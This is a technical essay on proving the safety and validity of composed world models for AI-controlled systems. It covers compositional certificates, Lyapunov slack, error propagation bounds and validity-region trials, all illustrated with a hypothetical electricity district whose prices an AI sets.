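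A certificate consists of three statements: *φ* picks out the safe states, *α* the inputs that the machine assumes, and *γ* the outputs that it guarantees. Someone then has to prove

$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(a)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,a)),\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

The induction argument for feedback loops depended on these two conditions. When the update gives a range, every value in that range must be safe.

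Suppose the proposed price range is *p*₀ to 40 pence. Demand is highest at the lowest price, so the households' certificate has the assumption *p*₀ ≤ *p* ≤ 40 and the guarantee *D* ≤ 310 − 4*p*₀. The safe states are the demands that satisfy this guarantee.

The guarantee *γ* refers only to outputs, so it can give one limit on demand for all the allowed prices, but it cannot express that demand stays close to 300 − 4*p* at each price. A submodel therefore has many certificates, and a narrower assumption usually allows a stronger guarantee.

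Category theory is useful here because the two implications have the same form as the two functions. The update maps a state and an input to the next state, and by the first implication, a safe state and a safe input lead to a safe next state. The view and the second implication match in the same way. A certified machine is therefore a kind of Moore machine built from sets with predicates attached, so the existing mathematics for composing machines also composes their certificates.

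### A certificate for the wiring

A wiring diagram also consists of two functions. The first selects the composite's output from the outputs of the inner boxes. The second computes each inner box's input from the inner outputs and the outer input. In the district, the first function maps (*D*, *I*, *T*) to *T*, the cable's temperature rise. The second maps the same three values and the price *p* to (*p*, *D*, *I*), the inputs of the households, the inverter and the cable.

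For *n* inner boxes, the diagram has a certificate if

$$\gamma_1\wedge\dots\wedge\gamma_n\wedge\alpha\Rightarrow\alpha_1\wedge\dots\wedge\alpha_n,\qquad \gamma_1\wedge\dots\wedge\gamma_n\Rightarrow\gamma,$$

with each statement applied to the values that the wires carry. The inner guarantees and the outer assumption together have to imply every inner assumption, and the inner guarantees have to imply the outer one. Capucci and Myers's rule COMP then states that a certified diagram turns certified submodels into a certified composite, with the assumption *α* and the guarantee *γ*. The composite's safe states are those in which every submodel is in a safe state.

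To apply the rule to the district, let *d* be the highest demand that the inverter's certificate covers, which cannot exceed the 220 kilowatts that its team tested. At 300 amperes, the cable formula *I*²/1500 gives a temperature rise of 60 degrees, and adding its error of 2 degrees gives 62.

| Submodel | Assumption | Safe states and guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Households | *p*₀ ≤ *p* ≤ 40 | *D* ≤ 310 − 4*p*₀ |
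| Inverter | *D* ≤ *d* | *I* ≤ 1.5*d* |
| Cable | *I* ≤ 300 | *T* ≤ 62 |

The outer assumption is the household assumption, so the first wire needs no further proof. The demand wire requires 310 − 4*p*₀ ≤ *d*, and the current wire requires 1.5*d* ≤ 300, or *d* ≤ 200. Both hold for some *d* exactly when 310 − 4*p*₀ ≤ 200, which gives *p*₀ ≥ 27.5. The chain rule and the contracts gave the same limit. If the three submodels' error limits are true, COMP then guarantees that the real cable stays at most 62 degrees above its surroundings at prices from 27.5 to 40 pence.

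If the inverter team submits a certificate for everything it tested, *d* is 220 and the guaranteed current is 330 amperes. The check at the cable then fails whatever the price, although the inverter is suitable. Someone has to notice that a certificate for the narrower range up to 200 kilowatts would pass. The contract calculation produced this narrower range automatically, because the inverter's contract contained the relation *I* = 1.5*D*.

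Whether the certificate applies also depends on the starting state. If the AI system takes over when the price has been 20 pence, real demand may be 230 kilowatts, which is outside the safe states. The certificate would not yet apply, even if the first price the AI system sets is 35 pence. In this simple chain, three steps at allowed prices bring all three submodels into safe states. A model of a cable that takes hours to cool might need much longer.

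COMP partly meets ARIA's requirement for incremental updating. If a new inverter model comes with a proof of the same assumption and guarantee, the rest of the district's proof remains valid. If the cable team extends its tests to 330 amperes, only the cable's certificate and the conditions that mention it need rechecking, though using the extra range also means choosing new limits upstream. The composite has a certificate of the same form as its parts, so it can serve as one certified box in a larger diagram.

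Participants at a December 2023 workshop, whose list of research questions Dalrymple printed in his thesis, asked whether one could construct safety proofs for a composite from those of its components. With COMP, one can do this for input-output composition of machines like these. COMP applies to the inverter and the cable only after a modeller has decided which of them sets the voltage and which sets the current.

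### Carrying a certificate from one model to another

The second rule, SUBST, applies when a map *σ* takes each state of a detailed model to a state of a simpler one and respects the way both models change. If the simple model has a certificate with safe states *φ*, the detailed model has one whose safe states are those that *σ* takes into *φ*. In the case of the thousand kitchens, these are all the combinations of individual demands that add up to no more than 200 kilowatts, and no one has to examine them one by one.

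SUBST lets a team prove results in a small model and use them in a large one, but the map between them has to be exact. If the kitchens' total differs from the simple model's prediction by even a kilowatt, the rule applies only if the simple model includes that difference in its range of possible demands. ARIA had also asked for approximate relationships with a bounded distance, and its active projects include one on metrics for such systems, led by Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa.

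SUBST could transfer the safety proof to the real cable through a map between the real district, as the detailed system, and the world model, as the simple one. This would require that the real district, seen through the model's variables, always behaves as the model allows, an assumption that only validation can support.

### Differential equations and slack

For submodels written as differential equations, a yes-or-no safe set is often less useful than a measure of how far the system is from equilibrium. Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions as this measure. A Lyapunov function *φ* gives every state a number, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling as the system runs, the system returns to equilibrium. An engineer can check that the number keeps falling without solving the equations.

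A submodel in a composite also receives disturbances from its neighbours. Let *α*(*a*) measure the size of a disturbance *a*, and let *γ* measure the size of the output. The simplest certificate requires

$$\dot\varphi\le\alpha(a)-\varphi(x),\qquad \gamma(v(x))\le\varphi(x),$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. The disturbance can push *φ* up, while the submodel's own recovery pulls it down, more strongly the further it has strayed. A small disturbance therefore causes only a small lasting deviation, a property that control engineers call input-to-state stability. The property may hold only within a bounded range of states and inputs, and the certificate then has a region of its own.

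Suppose that submodel 1 receives the outside disturbance *a* and sends a signal *m* to submodel 2, which has the output *o*. The obvious Lyapunov function for the pair is *φ*₁ + *φ*₂. Adding the two certificates leaves an unwanted term *α*₂(*m*), the disturbance that submodel 1 causes in submodel 2. Capucci and Myers pay for this term out of the recovery, and they call the amount paid the slack, *κ*. Their condition for certifying the connection is

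$$\alpha_1(a)+\kappa\bigl(\gamma_1(m)+\gamma_2(o)\bigr)\ge\alpha_1(a)+\alpha_2(m).$$

*α*₁(*a*) cancels. Since *κ* is increasing, it is enough that *κ*(*γ*₁(*m*)) ≥ *α*₂(*m*). The paper's example has *α*₁ in place of *α*₂. The subscripts appear to have been swapped, since *α*₁ measures the input to the first submodel, whereas the condition concerns the signal between the two submodels.

Each further connection has a slack as well, and the slacks add up. If their total is *λ*, the composite satisfies

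$$\dot\varphi\le\alpha_1(a)-\bigl(\varphi-\lambda(\varphi)\bigr).$$

There is enough slack if the remaining recovery, *φ* − *λ*(*φ*), grows steadily and without limit as *φ* grows. When *λ* is a constant multiple of *φ*, that constant must be less than 1.

Near a price of 33 pence, an extra penny in the district eventually lowers demand by 4 kilowatts and the cable's temperature by about 2 degrees. Suppose that demand and temperature each respond over roughly an hour. Let *a* be the number of pence above 33, *y* the fall in demand in units of 4 kilowatts, and *z* the fall in temperature in degrees. With the inverter treated as instantaneous, a simple model is

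$$\dot y=a-y,\qquad \dot z=2y-z.$$

For the households, *φ*₁ = *y*² works, because its rate of change is 2*ay* − 2*y*², which is at most *a*² − *y*². For the cable, *φ*₂ = *z*² gives a rate of change of at most 4*y*² − *z*². The connection then has a slack of 4*φ*, which is four times the available recovery, so the check fails.

The district can still be stable when this check fails. Control theorists have long known that submodels with this kind of stability remain stable when joined in a row. The check fails because *z*² gives the cable too much weight. With *φ*₂ = *z*²/8 it passes, since the disturbance term shrinks to *y*²/2, the slack is *φ*/2, and half of the recovery remains. In the long run *φ* is then at most 2*a*², so the temperature strays by at most 4 degrees for each penny. The true figure, from the equations, is 2. If the temperature must stay within 12 degrees of normal, the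 certificate allows the price to move by only 3 pence, although 6 would be safe in the model.

The total slack required can also depend on the order of assembly. Suppose a team adds a third submodel through a second connection that needs a slack of *φ*/2. If the team makes the two connections one after the other, the slacks add up to *φ*, no recovery remains and the check fails. If it makes both in a single wiring diagram, they use the recovery of different submodels, so a slack of *φ*/2 covers both and the check passes, even though the equations are the same. A team that builds its world model in stages may therefore have to rescale Lyapunov functions that were good enough before, or certify several connections at once.

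### Chance and ignorance in one model

Moore machines can have random updates. When Capucci and Myers run two submodels of this kind side by side, they multiply the probabilities, which treats the updates as independent. Suppose that demand is unusually high on 5 percent of evenings, and that the soil is too dry to cool the cable properly on 5 percent. If the two are independent, they coincide on 0.25 percent of evenings. But if hot, dry weather causes both, they may coincide on as many as 5 percent, twenty times as often. A composite can represent this only if someone adds a box for the weather and connects it to both submodels.

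The probability of staying safe also shrinks as a run gets longer. A submodel with a 95 percent chance of staying safe in each step has a 36 percent chance of staying safe for twenty steps, if the steps are independent. Capucci and Myers plan to extend their work to supermartingale certificates, a probabilistic relative of Lyapunov functions that can support claims about a whole run.

Often nobody knows how two risks are related, and Dalrymple argued that some sets of possibilities do not come with a probability measure. He therefore wanted the language to combine probability with nondeterminism, which represents such sets, and with partiality, which lets a model give no answer. ARIA's call suggested a baseline of credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions that the modeller treats as possible. For the demand and the soil, a credal set could contain every joint distribution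 in which each problem occurs on 5 percent of evenings. The probability of both occurring on the same evening would then lie between 0 and 5 percent, and a safety guarantee would have to allow for 5 percent.

Modellers could build a validity region into a submodel by making it partial, so that it has no output outside that region. If the inverter model had no output above 220 kilowatts, the district's composite model would have no output at 10 pence, rather than an unsupported temperature.

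Chance and nondeterminism are awkward to combine because their order can matter. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two cables is closed for maintenance, and then a fault hits one of the cables. The model assigns no probabilities to which cable the fault hits. In the worst case, the fault always hits the cable that is still open, so both are out of service with probability 1. If the fault comes before the coin toss, that probability is one half. Two teams could therefore connect the same two submodels in different orders and get different guarantees. The workshop participants called this property of the existing mathematics very inconvenient, and asked whether it would help to name each uncertain choice so that a model could record what depends on what.

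ARIA funded several projects on such questions. As of September 2026, Sam Staton's work at Oxford on categorical probability was still active, and a project on learning theory led by Vanessa Kosoy had closed. Dalrymple cites Kosoy's earlier work as one source for combining the three kinds of uncertainty.

### Finding the regions and checking them against the world

Neither the two theses nor the technical requirements in the April 2024 call define a validity region for a composite model or give a rule for calculating one from the regions of its parts. The COMP rule comes close, since its assumption *α* can serve as the composite's allowed conditions, but someone has to propose *α* and every inner limit before the rule can check them.

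AI systems could make many of these proposals. Ammann wants them to search for certificates, while a small trusted program checks each one and returns a counterexample for any that fails. In the district, a first attempt might be a lowest price of 25 pence and an inverter limit of 210 kilowatts. The checker would reject it because the current could reach 315 amperes. The next attempt could lower the inverter limit. A poor proposal would waste only computing time. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work and report no trial on a model of realistic size, so it is not yet clear how well such a search would handle dozens of submodels.

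This kind of search can't find the warm cabinet, because it only looks for proofs about the boxes and wires it is given, so people have to find it. Dalrymple expected teams of humans to audit the world models, and Ammann's plans include tools that would point auditors to hidden assumptions and edge cases. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That aim is realistic, but, as Davis noted, consistent assumptions can still be wrong.

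Both directors also want run-time monitoring, in which a program compares observations with the world model while the AI system is operating. This is the most direct test in ARIA's plans of whether a composite still matches the world, but its value depends on where the sensors are. At 30 pence, the district's model predicts a demand of 180 kilowatts and a temperature rise of about 49 degrees. Suppose that real demand is 200 kilowatts, well outside the household model's tolerance, but recent rain helps the soil carry heat away, so the rise is still 49 degrees. A monitor that measures only the price and the cable's temperature will report a match. When the soil dries out, the same demand will heat the cable by 60 degrees. A meter on the demand wire would have revealed the error before the soil dried out.

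## What theorems say is lost when models are joined

The contract calculations and the COMP rule require detailed statements about each part, such as the highest demand the households can produce. A team may know less, for instance only that each submodel is valid to a stated tolerance. Researchers in military simulation have studied what such limited knowledge implies about the combined model, because they hoped to assemble new training exercises from repositories of existing components.

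Weisel's *Models, Composability, and Validity* (2004) separates syntactic composability (whether components can be connected) from semantic composability (whether the models inside them can be meaningfully combined). Szabo's *Composable Simulation Models and Their Formal Validation* (2010) notes that joining two syntactically valid components always gives a syntactically valid composite. Joining models that are each valid against the world does not guarantee a composite that is also valid against the world.

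### Two valid models with an invalid composite

Weisel and his supervisor, Mikel Petty, developed a formal theory of semantic composability. Mahmood (2013) summarises its definitions in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*. A model is a computable function, which means a finite procedure turns each input into exactly one output. A simulation runs the model repeatedly and feeds what the model stored in memory into the next run. Joining model *g* to model *f* gives the composite *h*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

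The theory defines validity by comparison with a perfect model, whose outputs exactly match those of the real system. A model is valid if its simulation stays close to the perfect model's. In Szabo's account, "close" means that every state of the simulation is within a fixed tolerance of the corresponding state in the perfect model's simulation.

Two computable functions always combine into another computable function, so in theory any two models can be joined if their inputs and outputs fit. But Mahmood points out that the result is not guaranteed to be useful, and a small example shows why. Suppose the first real system passes a whole number on unchanged, while its model adds 1. With a tolerance of 1, this model is valid for every input. The second real system multiplies its input by 10, and its model does the same. The composite model returns 10*x* + 10 where the real pair returns 10*x*.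 Its error is always 10, so with the same tolerance it is valid for no input, even though both submodels are valid for every input.

Some submodels can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose the district's feeder has a circuit breaker that cuts the supply when the current exceeds 300 amperes, and that the breaker model is exact. If the real current is 300 amperes and the model of the current predicts 301, the composite predicts a blackout that does not happen. If the figures are swapped, it misses a real blackout. Halving the error in the predicted current would make such cases rarer, but near 300 amperes any error can change the answer.

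A valid composite can also have invalid parts. If one model always adds 5 to the right answer and the next always subtracts 5, both are invalid at a tolerance of 1, but their composite has no error. Replacing the second model with a more accurate one would make the composite worse. A successful test of a composite is therefore weak evidence that its parts are valid.

### When validity carries over

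The counterexample proves only that two valid models can have an invalid composite. Validity may still carry over for many particular pairs, and for some kinds of model one can prove that it does. People sometimes turn the counterexample into a much stronger claim, as Morse (2021) does in the email discussion *Credibility “for EACH USE”* by referring to "the provable impossibility of asserting the validity of the composition".

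The table lists some of these cases. They follow from the definitions alone if the real value passed between the two models lies within the downstream model's validity region. A "non-spreading" model never moves two inputs further apart, such as one that adds a constant or cuts off values above a limit.

| Upstream model | Downstream model | Largest possible error of the composite |
|---|---|---|
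| Exact | Within *ε*₂ | *ε*₂ |
| Within *ε*₁ | Exact and non-spreading | *ε*₁ |
| Within *ε*₁ | Within *ε*₂ and non-spreading | *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ |
| Within *ε*₁ | Exact, multiplies differences by up to *L* | *Lε*₁ |
| Within *ε*₁ | Exact, with a sudden jump | At least the size of the jump |

In the first two rows, the composite keeps the tolerance of its inexact part. In the third, it is valid at the sum of the two tolerances but may not be valid at either one alone. The counterexample is a case of the fourth row, with *L* = 10, and the circuit breaker is a case of the fifth. The downstream model's sensitivity to its input determines the outcome, and a bare statement that a model is valid does not specify that sensitivity.

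In the same email discussion, Waites (2021) thinks the pessimistic claim is probably true of models in general, but gives two exceptions. The first is a system of differential equations whose rate of change is a sum of two parts. A program can advance the system by a small time step *h* using only the first part, then advance the result using only the second, and keep alternating. Waites says the error is of order *h*, so halving the step roughly halves it. Physicists use this method to calculate particle paths in synchrotrons, with one model for the regions near the magnets and another for the regions far from them.

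The same applies to the cable. Suppose the current alone would heat it by 60 degrees an hour, and the soil alone would cool it by one degree an hour for each degree it is above its surroundings. Together they bring the cable to 60 degrees above its surroundings. A program that alternates between cooling and heating in six-minute steps settles at about 63 degrees after each heating step, and with three-minute steps at about 61.5.

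This theorem about a composite is a verification result, because it bounds the distance between the program's answer and the solution of the combined equation. If the soil is drier than the equation assumes, the program will still converge on the wrong temperature as the steps get shorter.

Waites's second exception is the Petri net, a kind of model in which tokens move between places. Petri nets can be joined freely, and the composite always has well-defined behaviour. Waites adds that whether this is the behaviour one wants is "a slightly different question".

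### How far the theory reaches

Szabo criticises Petty and Weisel's theory as too simple for real simulations. Its models work only with integers and produce outputs instantly, whereas most simulations have to represent time. The models also run strictly one after another, so the theory cannot properly represent a signal that splits to feed two components or two signals that merge. Even the district needs a split if the price goes to a battery controller as well as to the households.

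Page (2007), in *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection*, is more favourable. He reports that Weisel, Petty and Mielke compared their theory with Zeigler's discrete-event formalism, which does represent time, and found the two analytically equivalent. A modeller can represent time in their theory by, for example, storing a clock reading in a model's memory. Szabo's objections matter less for the counterexample than for positive results, because any richer theory that still includes functions such as "add 1" and "multiply by 10" also includes a valid pair with an invalid composite.

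Page also describes work on how hard it is to choose components from a collection so that together they meet a set of objectives. He studied this problem with a colleague, Opper. Petty, Weisel and Mielke added the case in which two models each meet an objective but their combination does not, which they call anti-emergent. They proved that a general form of the selection problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This makes it hard for a computer to assemble a world model from a library of thousands of parts, but it doesn't hinder a team that has already chosen its three submodels and wants to know whether they work together.

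### Behaviour that no part has

The composites discussed so far behave like their parts, only less accurately. A composite can also behave in ways that do not appear in any summary of its parts. Category theorists describe this with a functor, here a rule *B* that assigns a behaviour to every open system and respects the ways systems connect.

Write *G* ; *H* for the system that results from connecting *G* to *H*. There are two ways to work out its behaviour. One can connect the systems and then study the result, which gives *B*(*G* ; *H*). Or one can study them separately and combine the findings, which gives *B*(*G*) ; *B*(*H*). The functor is strong if the two answers always agree. It is lax if they are related only by

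$$B(G)\,;B(H)\;\subseteq\;B(G\,;H).$$

If the functor is lax, every behavior assembled from the parts occurs in the composite, but the composite may have others as well. If it is oplax, the separate findings may include combinations that never occur. A lax functor is worse for a safety guarantee because analyzing the parts can miss an accident, whereas an oplax functor only leads to needless caution.

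The gap is easy to see in Petri nets. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add them to others. In an open Petri net, some places are shared with the surroundings, and two nets are connected by merging their shared places. One place can be reached from another if some sequence of transitions carries a token between them.

Suppose one team models a district's feeder and another models the district's households. Each team's net has two transitions, and the nets share three places: "feeder off", "appliances waiting" and "surge".

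| Team | Transition |
|---|---|
| Feeder | Overload → feeder off |
| Feeder | Appliances waiting → surge |
| Households | Feeder off → appliances waiting |
| Households | Surge → main fuse blown |

The feeder team reports that, in its net, an overload can only switch off the feeder. The household team reports that, of the shared conditions, only a surge can blow the main fuse in its net. Someone who combines the two reports concludes that an overload can't blow the fuse.

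In the joined net, the fuse can blow. The overload switches the feeder off, leaving every heater and freezer waiting to restart. When the power returns, they all start at once, and the surge blows the fuse. The token crosses from the feeder net to the household net, back, and then to the household net again. Neither report mentions the return trip, because each team considered only what goes in at one end and comes out at the other.

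*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with the same pattern to show that reachability is a lax functor. The loss depends on what the teams report. If both teams list every connection between places at the edges of their nets, including those that begin and end on the shared boundary, the feeder team's list also contains "appliances waiting → surge" and the household team's also contains "feeder off → appliances waiting". Chaining entries from the two lists then gives the route from overload to blown fuse.

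Such lists are always enough for nets that move a single token, because any route through the composite is a series of stretches that each lie within one net. A team can therefore sometimes close the gap by asking for a fuller report, without seeing inside the other team's model.

### Measuring the gap

To describe a failure beyond showing that it exists, Puca and colleagues define two ordered sets, called the zeroth and first homotopy posets. For reachability, the zeroth poset records the connections that the composite has but the combined reports lack. Its smallest entries are single missing connections, and its larger entries are collections that include at least one. In their graph, as in the district's nets, exactly one connection is missing, from the input to the output. The first poset records a different failure, in which two different combinations of part-behaviours produce the same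 behaviour of the whole. This failure never occurs for reachability.

In the paper's graph, modifying the first part by merging two of its boundary points adds the missing connection to the combined reports. Modifications of this kind, which include adding a connection, never make an explained connection unexplained, but they can create new connections in the composite that need their own explanation.

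The gap isn't always a defect. In quantum mechanics, two particles can have a joint state that no pair of separate states produces, and Puca and colleagues describe this entanglement with the same posets. The method organises a gap that someone has already found, so a safety team has to know the composite's behaviour before it can list what the parts left out. Puca and colleagues call their examples proofs of concept.

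*Failures of Compositionality* (Bumpus, Capucci and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite failure, in which the parts fit together at every interface but no whole matches them all. Suppose direct-current cables join three substations, A, B and C, in a triangle, and a different team models each cable. The first team finds A to be 2 volts above B, the second finds B to be 2 volts above C, and the third finds C to be 2 volts above A. Any two of these findings are compatible, but no three voltages satisfy all of them, because going once around the triangle would put A 6 volts below itself.

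In their terms, the three findings form a matching family, which is a set of local data that agree wherever the parts overlap. The rule that assigns possible data to each system is a presheaf. They call it lavish if every matching family comes from at least one state of the whole, separated if it comes from at most one, and a sheaf if it comes from exactly one. To measure how far a presheaf is from being lavish, they use a version of zeroth Čech cohomology,

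$$H^0=\frac{\text{matching families}}{\text{matching families that come from the whole}}.$$

The quotient treats two families as equal if their difference comes from the whole. For the triangle, only the sum of the differences around the loop remains. The findings fit together if this sum is zero. Here it is 6 volts, so no composite can reproduce all three findings exactly, even though each team is within a tolerance of 2 volts if the true differences are all zero.

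This measure can sometimes be calculated efficiently. Bumpus and colleagues prove that if a presheaf is separated and also flasque, meaning that any data on a part can be extended to the whole, then the cohomology is lavish. Under further technical conditions, an existing algorithm can then calculate it quickly for large systems built from small pieces. The triangle meets both requirements, but it is an open question which practical problems do.

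Bumpus and colleagues also looked for a general repair. They want a repaired presheaf that has a solution exactly when the original has one, without making the number of solutions too large. Sheafification, the standard way to turn a presheaf into a sheaf, does not meet this requirement. Applied to the triangle, it would accept the three incompatible findings as a new state of the whole. They add that no method can meet the requirement for every presheaf unless a widely held belief about computational complexity is false.

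Both measures compare a composite with its parts. Neither includes a tolerance *ε* or a measurement of the real system, so neither yields a validity region. A team could use them to find missing connections and contradictory findings, but would need another kind of calculation to find out how wrong the composite's numbers are.

### How errors grow along a chain

The earlier counterexample left out the downstream model's sensitivity to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant *L* measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which a model can multiply the difference between two inputs. A model that multiplies its input by 10 has *L* = 10, while a model whose output jumps suddenly has no Lipschitz constant.

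Let *g* and *f* be the upstream and downstream models, and let *g*\* and *f*\* be the real systems. The upstream model is accurate to within *ε*₁ and the downstream model to within *ε*₂. One can split the composite's error into the part that *f* inherits and the part that it adds:

$$|f(g(x))-f^*(g^*(x))|\le|f(g(x))-f(g^*(x))|+|f(g^*(x))-f^*(g^*(x))|\le L\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

The first term compares the same model at two inputs that differ by at most *ε*₁, so it is at most *Lε*₁. The second term compares the model with reality at the same input, which the downstream team tested. This step is justified only if the real intermediate value *g*\*(*x*) lies within that team's validity region, as the chain rule already required.

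In the district, the predicted current may be wrong by up to 15 amperes. The cable formula *I*²/1500 gets steeper as the current rises, so for currents up to 300 amperes, *L* is the slope at 300, which is 0.4 degrees per ampere. The inherited error is at most 6 degrees, and adding the cable team's own 2 degrees gives a total of at most 8. The direct calculation with contracts gave 7.85 degrees at the worst allowed price. The Lipschitz bound is slightly looser because it applies the steepest slope everywhere.

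For longer chains, one repeats the step. If every submodel has the same constant *L* and adds the same error *ε*, the total after *n* submodels is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

With ten submodels and an error of 1 unit each, this is just under 2 units if *L* = 0.5, 10 units if *L* = 1, and 1,023 units if *L* = 2. A chain of accurate submodels can therefore be useless if they are too sensitive to input errors. If they dampen errors, the chain can be any length. Teams that want to use a submodel in a chain need to know its sensitivity as well as its tolerance.

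### How errors grow around a loop

Suppose that two submodels in a feedback loop add errors *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be their sensitivities to each other's outputs. Their total errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ then satisfy

$$e_1\le\varepsilon_1+L_1e_2,\qquad e_2\le\varepsilon_2+L_2e_1.$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives *e*₁ ≤ *ε*₁ + *L*₁*ε*₂ + *L*₁*L*₂*e*₁. The product *L*₁*L*₂ bounds the loop gain. If it is less than 1, one can solve for the error:

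$$e_1\le\frac{\varepsilon_1+L_1\varepsilon_2}{1-L_1L_2}.$$

Control engineers call the requirement *L*₁*L*₂ < 1 the small-gain condition. The algebra assumes that the errors are finite. This assumption is easy to justify for a loop with a delay, because the error starts finite and each trip around the loop adds less than the last. Slack in Capucci and Myers's certificates plays a similar role for differential equations.

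The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary. It doesn't depend on the sign of the feedback, so it is equally strict for loops that correct errors and loops that reinforce them. If two submodels respond gradually and counteract each other, the loop can be stable even with a gain of 2. If a composite model fails the small-gain test, the team loses this guarantee but may still find another.

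Approximate simulation relations extend the same idea to models whose states change over time. Such a relation pairs states of a detailed model with states of a simple one whose outputs are within a distance *δ*. For every step the detailed model can take from a paired state, the simple model must have a step that leaves the two in paired states again. If the two models start in paired states, their outputs stay within *δ* of each other for as long as they run.

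Suppose a detailed model of a thousand kitchens calculates total demand at each step as half the previous total plus a response to the price. A simpler model does the same but leaves out effects worth up to 1 kilowatt per step. If the two totals start within 2 kilowatts of each other, the next difference is at most half of 2 plus 1, which is 2 again, so "within 2 kilowatts" is an approximate simulation relation. A 1-kilowatt limit would not work, because the difference could grow to 1.5. A proof that the simple model never exceeds 198 kilowatts then shows that the detailed one never exceeds 200. Unlike the rule SUBST, this argument does not need an exact map between the models.

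When two such models are joined in a loop, the distance *δ* of each makes the other's inputs slightly wrong. Something like the small-gain condition is again needed to keep the two distances from increasing each other without bound.

### The district with a feedback loop

Suppose the AI system now responds to the cable's load. It chooses an equilibrium price *p*₀ and raises the next price by *k* pence for each ampere the current is above its expected value, or lowers it by *k* pence for each ampere below.

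Let *d* be the difference between real demand and the demand expected at *p*₀, which is 300 − 4*p*₀ kilowatts. An extra kilowatt adds 1.5 amperes, which raises the next price by 1.5*k* pence, which lowers the next demand by 6*k* kilowatts. The household model's own error *w* is at most 10 kilowatts in either direction, so

$$d_{n+1}=-6k\,d_n+w_n,\qquad |d_{n+1}|\le 6k\,|d_n|+10.$$

The loop gain has magnitude 6*k*. If this is less than 1 and the deviation in demand starts at no more than 10/(1 − 6*k*) kilowatts, the deviation never exceeds that bound.

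This larger deviation narrows the range of equilibrium prices from both sides. Demand must stay at or below 200 kilowatts to keep the current within the cable team's 300 amperes, which requires a higher *p*₀. The price itself now moves by up to 1.5*k* times the demand deviation and must not exceed 40 pence, which requires a lower *p*₀. Together, these conditions give

$$25+\frac{2.5}{1-6k}\;\le\;p_0\;\le\;40-\frac{15k}{1-6k}.$$

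| *k* (pence per ampere) | Loop gain | Largest demand deviation | Allowed equilibrium prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 kW | 27.5 to 40 pence |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 14.3 kW | 28.6 to 38.9 pence |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 25 kW | 31.25 to 36.25 pence |
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 100 kW | None |
| 1/6 | 1 | No bound | None |

At *k* = 0.1, the range is 5 pence wide instead of 12.5. It disappears at about *k* = 0.119, where the deviation is 35 kilowatts and the two limits meet at 33.75 pence. The loop is still stable at that point. A team that checked only for stability would accept any *k* below 1/6, including many values for which no price is allowed.

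At *k* = 1/6, an unlucky series of errors can add 10 kilowatts to the deviation at every step. With an equilibrium price of 33 pence, demand could be 10 kilowatts too high, then 20 too low, then 30 too high. The rule would then set a price of 40.5 pence, which the household team never tested. From then on, the tests no longer support even the assumption that the household model is accurate to within 10 kilowatts.

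The worst case depends on the order of the errors. At *k* = 0.1, if households always use 10 kilowatts more than predicted, the rising price curbs their use and the deviation settles at 6.25 kilowatts, so the feedback helps. If the error alternates between 10 kilowatts too much and 10 too little, each price change adds to the next error, and the deviation approaches 25 kilowatts. A trial during a steady heatwave could therefore make the feedback look like an improvement. The household team's statement "within ±10 kilowatts" covers both patterns, and the team would have to record how its errors change from one step to the next before anyone could justify a wider range.

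None of the submodels' validity statements include *k*, and the household, inverter and cable teams could not have included it, because *k* is a property of the AI system that sets the price. So the composite's validity region depends on the behaviour of the AI system whose safety it is meant to help prove. Once someone declares the loop and its gain, the new region takes a few lines to calculate, and a specification could limit *k* to 0.1 in advance.

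The calculation covers only declared loops. Suppose high demand lowers the voltage, so electric heaters give off less heat and have to run longer afterwards. If each extra kilowatt of demand adds another 0.3 kilowatts two steps later, the worst deviation at *k* = 0.1 is 100 kilowatts and no equilibrium price is allowed. A team that has not noticed this effect will still calculate a worst deviation of 25 kilowatts and an allowed range of 31.25 to 36.25 pence.

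## Writing validity regions down: what trials have found

That calculation fails only because no one declared the heaters' effect. Every rule so far, from the chain rule to the loop bound, applies only to conditions that someone has already written down. Few trials have tested how completely people can list the conditions on their own models, and most of those used small problems.

### Twenty-nine conditions on a falling ball

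Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005), in *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, ran a contest using a very simple model, which calculates the position and speed of a smooth sphere falling through a fluid, slowed by buoyancy and drag. Nine students and faculty members had two weeks to list every condition under which reusing the model, or joining it to another, could give invalid results, with a small prize for finding the most. They could ignore programming questions such as the choice of numerical method.

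Spiegel and colleagues pooled the answers, discussed them with the contestants and others, and removed duplicates to produce a master list of 29 conditions. The three best contestants had found 21, 19 and 16 of them, and every contestant missed some that others had stated explicitly. The researchers do not claim that the list is complete.

The contest was small and informal, and some of the conditions look farfetched. One requires the ball to be much larger than the Planck length, which would matter to very few users. But engineers probably rarely spend two weeks looking for the unstated conditions of a one-page model, and a model of a district's households would have many more conditions to find.

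Only three of the 29 conditions concern the ball's position and speed, the two quantities that change during a run. The ball must stay well below the speed of sound and the speed of light, and its Reynolds number, which combines speed, size and the fluid's viscosity, must stay between 0.01 and 10 million. A program could check these three conditions while the model runs. Nineteen of the others concern fixed properties, such as a constant fluid temperature, and seven concern how the ball, the fluid and the Earth affect each other.

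A golf ball can pass all three running checks and still be outside the validity region. According to Spiegel and colleagues, dimples make the flow turbulent at a Reynolds number of 40,000 instead of 400,000. A golf ball falling through air at 30 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 85,000, which is well inside the model's range, but the flow is already turbulent. The model has no variable for dimples, so it calculates the wrong drag.

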